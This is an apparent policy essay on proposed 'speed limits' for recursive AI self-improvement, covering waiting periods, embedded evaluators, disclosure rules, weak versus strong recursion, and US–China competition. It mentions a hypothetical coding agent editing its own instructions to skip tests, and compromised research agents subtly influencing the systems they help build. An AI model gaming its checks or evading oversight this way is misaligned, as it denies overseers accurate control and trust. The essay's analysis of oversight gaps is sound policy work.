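A speed limit works only if somebody can tell whether a company is obeying it. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The company's prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, which is some evidence that the delay was real, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. But outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a new model had done capability research on day 9 of a 14-day wait.

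The main proposed answer is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that they would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Amodei says it has since started working with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and thezvi's *AI #197* reports that it has announced at least some form of the arrangement.

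An evaluator with access to the records could see which employees and agents had used a new model, and when, but would find it harder to tell what they had used it for. Anthropic exempts safety research from its wait, but making a model follow instructions better can make it both safer and more useful. If the company decides which projects count as safety research, the exemption could become very large. To prevent this, the evaluators could approve exempt projects before they start.

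Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason not to annoy it, and the company may decide what they can publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of METR's best evidence. Under Khanna's plan, independent auditors would work in every frontier lab and report directly to the federal agency, which could then act on evidence too sensitive to publish. This might solve much of the redaction problem. The auditors could still become too friendly with lab staff, so rotating them would be sensible.

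*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, identifies a more basic gap. AI companies don't systematically report what share of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Requiring those figures would be a modest first step, and regulators would need them to judge whether a speed limit was working. None of the figures would show how carefully people review AI's work, so a disclosure law should also require measurements of how often reviewers catch problems.

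Sarma and colleagues also warn that research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps build. Khanna's criminal penalties apply to employees, so they might deter a person from disabling a safeguard but would do little against a compromised agent. Limits on what agents can access would have to address that risk.

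### Would a law ban ordinary AI-assisted development?

In *Iron Makes Iron*, written for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, OpenAI employee Dean Ball worries that laws against recursive self-improvement would forbid weak recursion, which he considers harmless. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, which Ball thinks has never happened, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor.

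Ball wants laws to prevent AI from controlling the development of its successors without practical human oversight. He objects to banning weak recursion, which AI researchers have relied on for years. He argues that such a ban would harm medicine, the economy and safety work, because companies use AI to monitor agents, find security holes and study how models behave. Ball reads METR's findings at Anthropic as evidence of weak recursion, since people probably still choose most of the goals and tasks. He also thinks weak recursion has a limit, because AI assistants need expensive computing power.

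This is a strong argument against the Sanders and Casar pause, which would stop advanced AI development even if people were in control of it. It is weaker against Khanna's ban, which covers models that improve themselves and so may still allow AI-assisted development. Amodei's speed limit falls in between, because it would delay weak recursion without banning it. During the delay, human researchers couldn't use the new model for capability research, even as an assistant.

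The case for restricting even weak recursion is that it can gradually turn into strong recursion. A company might first let AI write the code, then choose the experiments, then interpret the results, with an engineer still approving each release. People would formally remain in charge, but at some point they would have stopped understanding what they approved, and nobody could say when. Ball accepts that weak recursion could make AI progress faster than ever within about a year, and that this could significantly increase the risks. He proposes embedded evaluators, audits, cybersecurity and disclosure of incidents. These would help reveal the transition to strong recursion, but somebody would still need the power to stop it.

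Lawmakers would also have to define the activity they wanted to restrict. Under a broad definition of recursive self-improvement, Khanna's bill could prohibit the coding agent from editing one line of its own instructions to skip some tests unless a federal agency approved the edit first. The bill would cover only a model that designs, trains and adopts its successor by itself if the definition were narrow. Khanna told NBC that this isn't yet possible, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

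The words "on their own" also leave a loophole. If an engineer clicks "accept" on every proposal without reading it, a company could argue that the model isn't changing anything on its own. A law could close this loophole by requiring that anyone who approves changes to training code or safety controls understand the evidence, be free to refuse, and work for a team that catches a minimum share of the faults planted to test it.

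A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty because inspectors need to know when the company finished a model and what it used the model for, not who designed the successor. But the law would have to define "finished", or a company could use a nearly complete version for research before the wait began. It would also have to define a frontier model, since Anthropic's rule applies only to models that advance the frontier of capabilities. A company could release a series of small updates and claim that none of them advanced the frontier.

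### Competition with other countries

A legal wait would apply to every American developer, which removes the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge to pause, but it wouldn't apply to developers in China. If both sides needed 90 days to build a successor, an American company with a 60-day wait could complete at most about 2.4 generations a year, compared with 4.1 for a Chinese rival with no wait. The gap would be smaller if American researchers made good use of their older models during the wait, but it would still grow over several years.

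Amodei gives this as one reason not to stop AI development altogether, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Khanna wants a US–China treaty to ban self-improving AI and monitor the leading labs. He argues that China doesn't want to lose control of its models either, and that as a more closed society it has more to fear from them. The Sanders and Casar bill would also make international agreements a goal of US policy, with export controls to prevent other countries from building superintelligence.

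A shared interest in control makes an agreement possible, but each side would need to trust that the other was keeping it. Scientific American notes that Anthropic has cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to tell from outside a data centre whether an AI is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. Embedded evaluators could also help, though each country would have to open its most secretive companies to people the other side trusted.

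### Is a speed limit too weak?

Many critics of Amodei's proposal think it would permit almost everything they fear. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, called the proposed waiting periods too short and said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports his criticism of the 14-day wait. Even with a 90-day wait, generations could arrive faster than they do now if companies currently take, say, six months over each one.

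Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude would reach a critical level of ability after six more generations. Six of Anthropic's own 14-day waits would total 84 days. Six legal waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months of delay, or perhaps half of that if work with older models continued throughout. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By that measure, the legal wait might just be enough, but Anthropic's rule, which Amodei calls a first small step, falls far short.

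The underlying disagreement is over how much time safety research needs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, a domestic speed limit is too weak even if every company obeys it.

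Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, object to judging models case by case. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. This is a serious problem for any licensing system, including Khanna's. It would matter less if regulators refused approval whenever the evidence was inconclusive, but they would then refuse often, and companies would put them under great pressure to grant it.

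Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the essay's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden certain state AI laws and allowed the government to block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says that advocating for his five principles will be one of his top priorities and that states should remain largely free to adopt stronger protections. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the strong federal bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
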